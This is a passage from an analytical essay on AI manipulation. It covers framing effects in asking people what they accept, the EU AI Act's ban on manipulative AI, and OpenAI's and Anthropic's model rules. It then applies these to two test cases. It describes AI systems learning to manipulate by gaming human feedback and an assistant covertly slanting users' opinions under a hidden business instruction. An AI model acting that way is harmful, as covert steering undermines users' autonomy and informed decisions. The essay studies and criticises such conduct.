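Reflective endorsement requires asking the person whether they regret what happened, and negotiated standards require asking the people affected what they would accept. In both cases, the answers could depend on how the question is worded. For example, "Did the assistant help you see things more clearly?" and "Did the assistant change your mind?" could get different answers about the same conversation. Hypothetical agreement doesn't avoid this problem, because any prediction of what people would agree to has to be based on something they said or did.

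One response is to ask the question in several ways and count only the answers that stay the same. By that standard, the disease problem gives no mandate for either program, since the majority changed with the wording. But if none of the wordings mentions that the assistant earns a commission, approval can be stable across all of them and still depend on the omission. Someone an AI has thoroughly manipulated may also give stable answers.

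Competing frames help expose omissions, because the other side has a reason to mention what was left out, such as a commission. Druckman's experiments suggest that competing frames can shrink framing effects considerably. The frames have to come from independent sources, because an assistant that writes both sides can make one weaker.

Giving people time to reflect removes influence that fades, such as the changes in how people rated job features, which faded within a week. It does less about influence that lasts, and people can't always wait. Having someone other than the developer write the questions would also help.

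None of this produces an answer free of framing, but it is enough if no single party can decide the result by choosing the wording. If a person's answers still depend on the wording, we should conclude that they haven't decided. The AI should then follow the standard of the good assistant by explaining the options and leaving the choice open.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) applies only to cases that meet all four of its conditions. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions.

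The first is that someone must place the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. So both the company that develops the system and the business that deploys it are responsible.

The system must also use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques." The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They often exploit cognitive biases. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Despite the word "purposefully," no human has to intend the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also emphasizes. An AI may have learned to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback. The Commission exempts incidental behavior if the company has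 taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely.

The technique must also have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" behavior, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. For the Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI may be affecting them. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behavior changed, only that this was likely. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can look at a specific person when the AI tailors its influence to individuals. Under the consumer law that the Commission uses as a guide, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. A framing effect could therefore count as material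 distortion, but minor influence and lawful persuasion don't.

Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm builds up, lasts or can be reversed. Brief, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise dangerously hard. If users could foreseeably suffer a heart attack and the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the provider didn't intend the harm.

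National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and EU countries had to designate them by August 2, 2025. They can start a case themselves or respond to a complaint from anyone affected. If the case crosses borders, the European Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

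The law thus combines the criteria of openness, reasons, aim and harm, but gives no formal role to endorsement. A lasting change in what someone wants matters legally only if it leads to a harmful decision, however an AI produced the change.

### Company rules and two test cases

AI developers have written broader rules for their own models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that the assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own." They counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models said that Claude shouldn't use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency." It also included a version of the openness test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude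 wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Both companies' rules apply even without significant harm. But these are rules for training and judging models, and users can't complain to a market surveillance authority if a company breaks them.

If a company sold the slanted writing assistant in the EU without mentioning the slant, the hidden instruction to favor one side would probably count as a purposefully manipulative technique. Adding a warning might not make the assistant legal, given how little warnings helped. Distortion is harder to establish, because the experiments measured opinions and not decisions. Significant harm is harder still to establish, because a modest shift in one writer's opinion of standardized testing doesn't obviously hurt anyone. The case for significant harm would be much stronger if millions of people used the assistant every day before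 an election, because of the scale and the cumulative effect.

The company rules are stricter about this assistant. Claude's constitution would not allow Claude to act this way if it concealed the slant. OpenAI's Model Spec is less clear. It describes leaving out opposing arguments as steering, but the agenda here belongs to the business that wrote the instruction, not to the assistant.

These rules give almost no reason to object to the neutral conversation. The AI had no hidden aim, made no recommendation and named no values, yet people's priorities moved toward their own interests for a few minutes.

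| | Slanted writing assistant | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban: manipulative technique | Probably | No |
| EU ban: distorted decision | Possible, but not measured | Not shown |
| EU ban: significant harm | Unlikely from one essay, more likely at scale | Unlikely |
| Company rules | Conflicts with them if the slant is hidden | Complies |
| Good assistant | Fails, because it steers a contested opinion | Passes on its instructions |
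| Bounded influence | Counts the shift in opinion | Counts the shift in values, though it is brief |

Most of the rules cover how an AI tries to influence people, so they miss unintended effects. Bounded influence is the exception because it compares people's preferences with a baseline, whatever method the AI used. A developer could apply that part of Kanwal and Tran's proposal without the rest by regularly asking a sample of users about their values before and after conversations and comparing them with people who didn't use the AI. If the same shift kept appearing, the developer could no longer call it an accident. On Klenk's account, leaving the assistant unchanged after that would be careless enough to count as manipulation.
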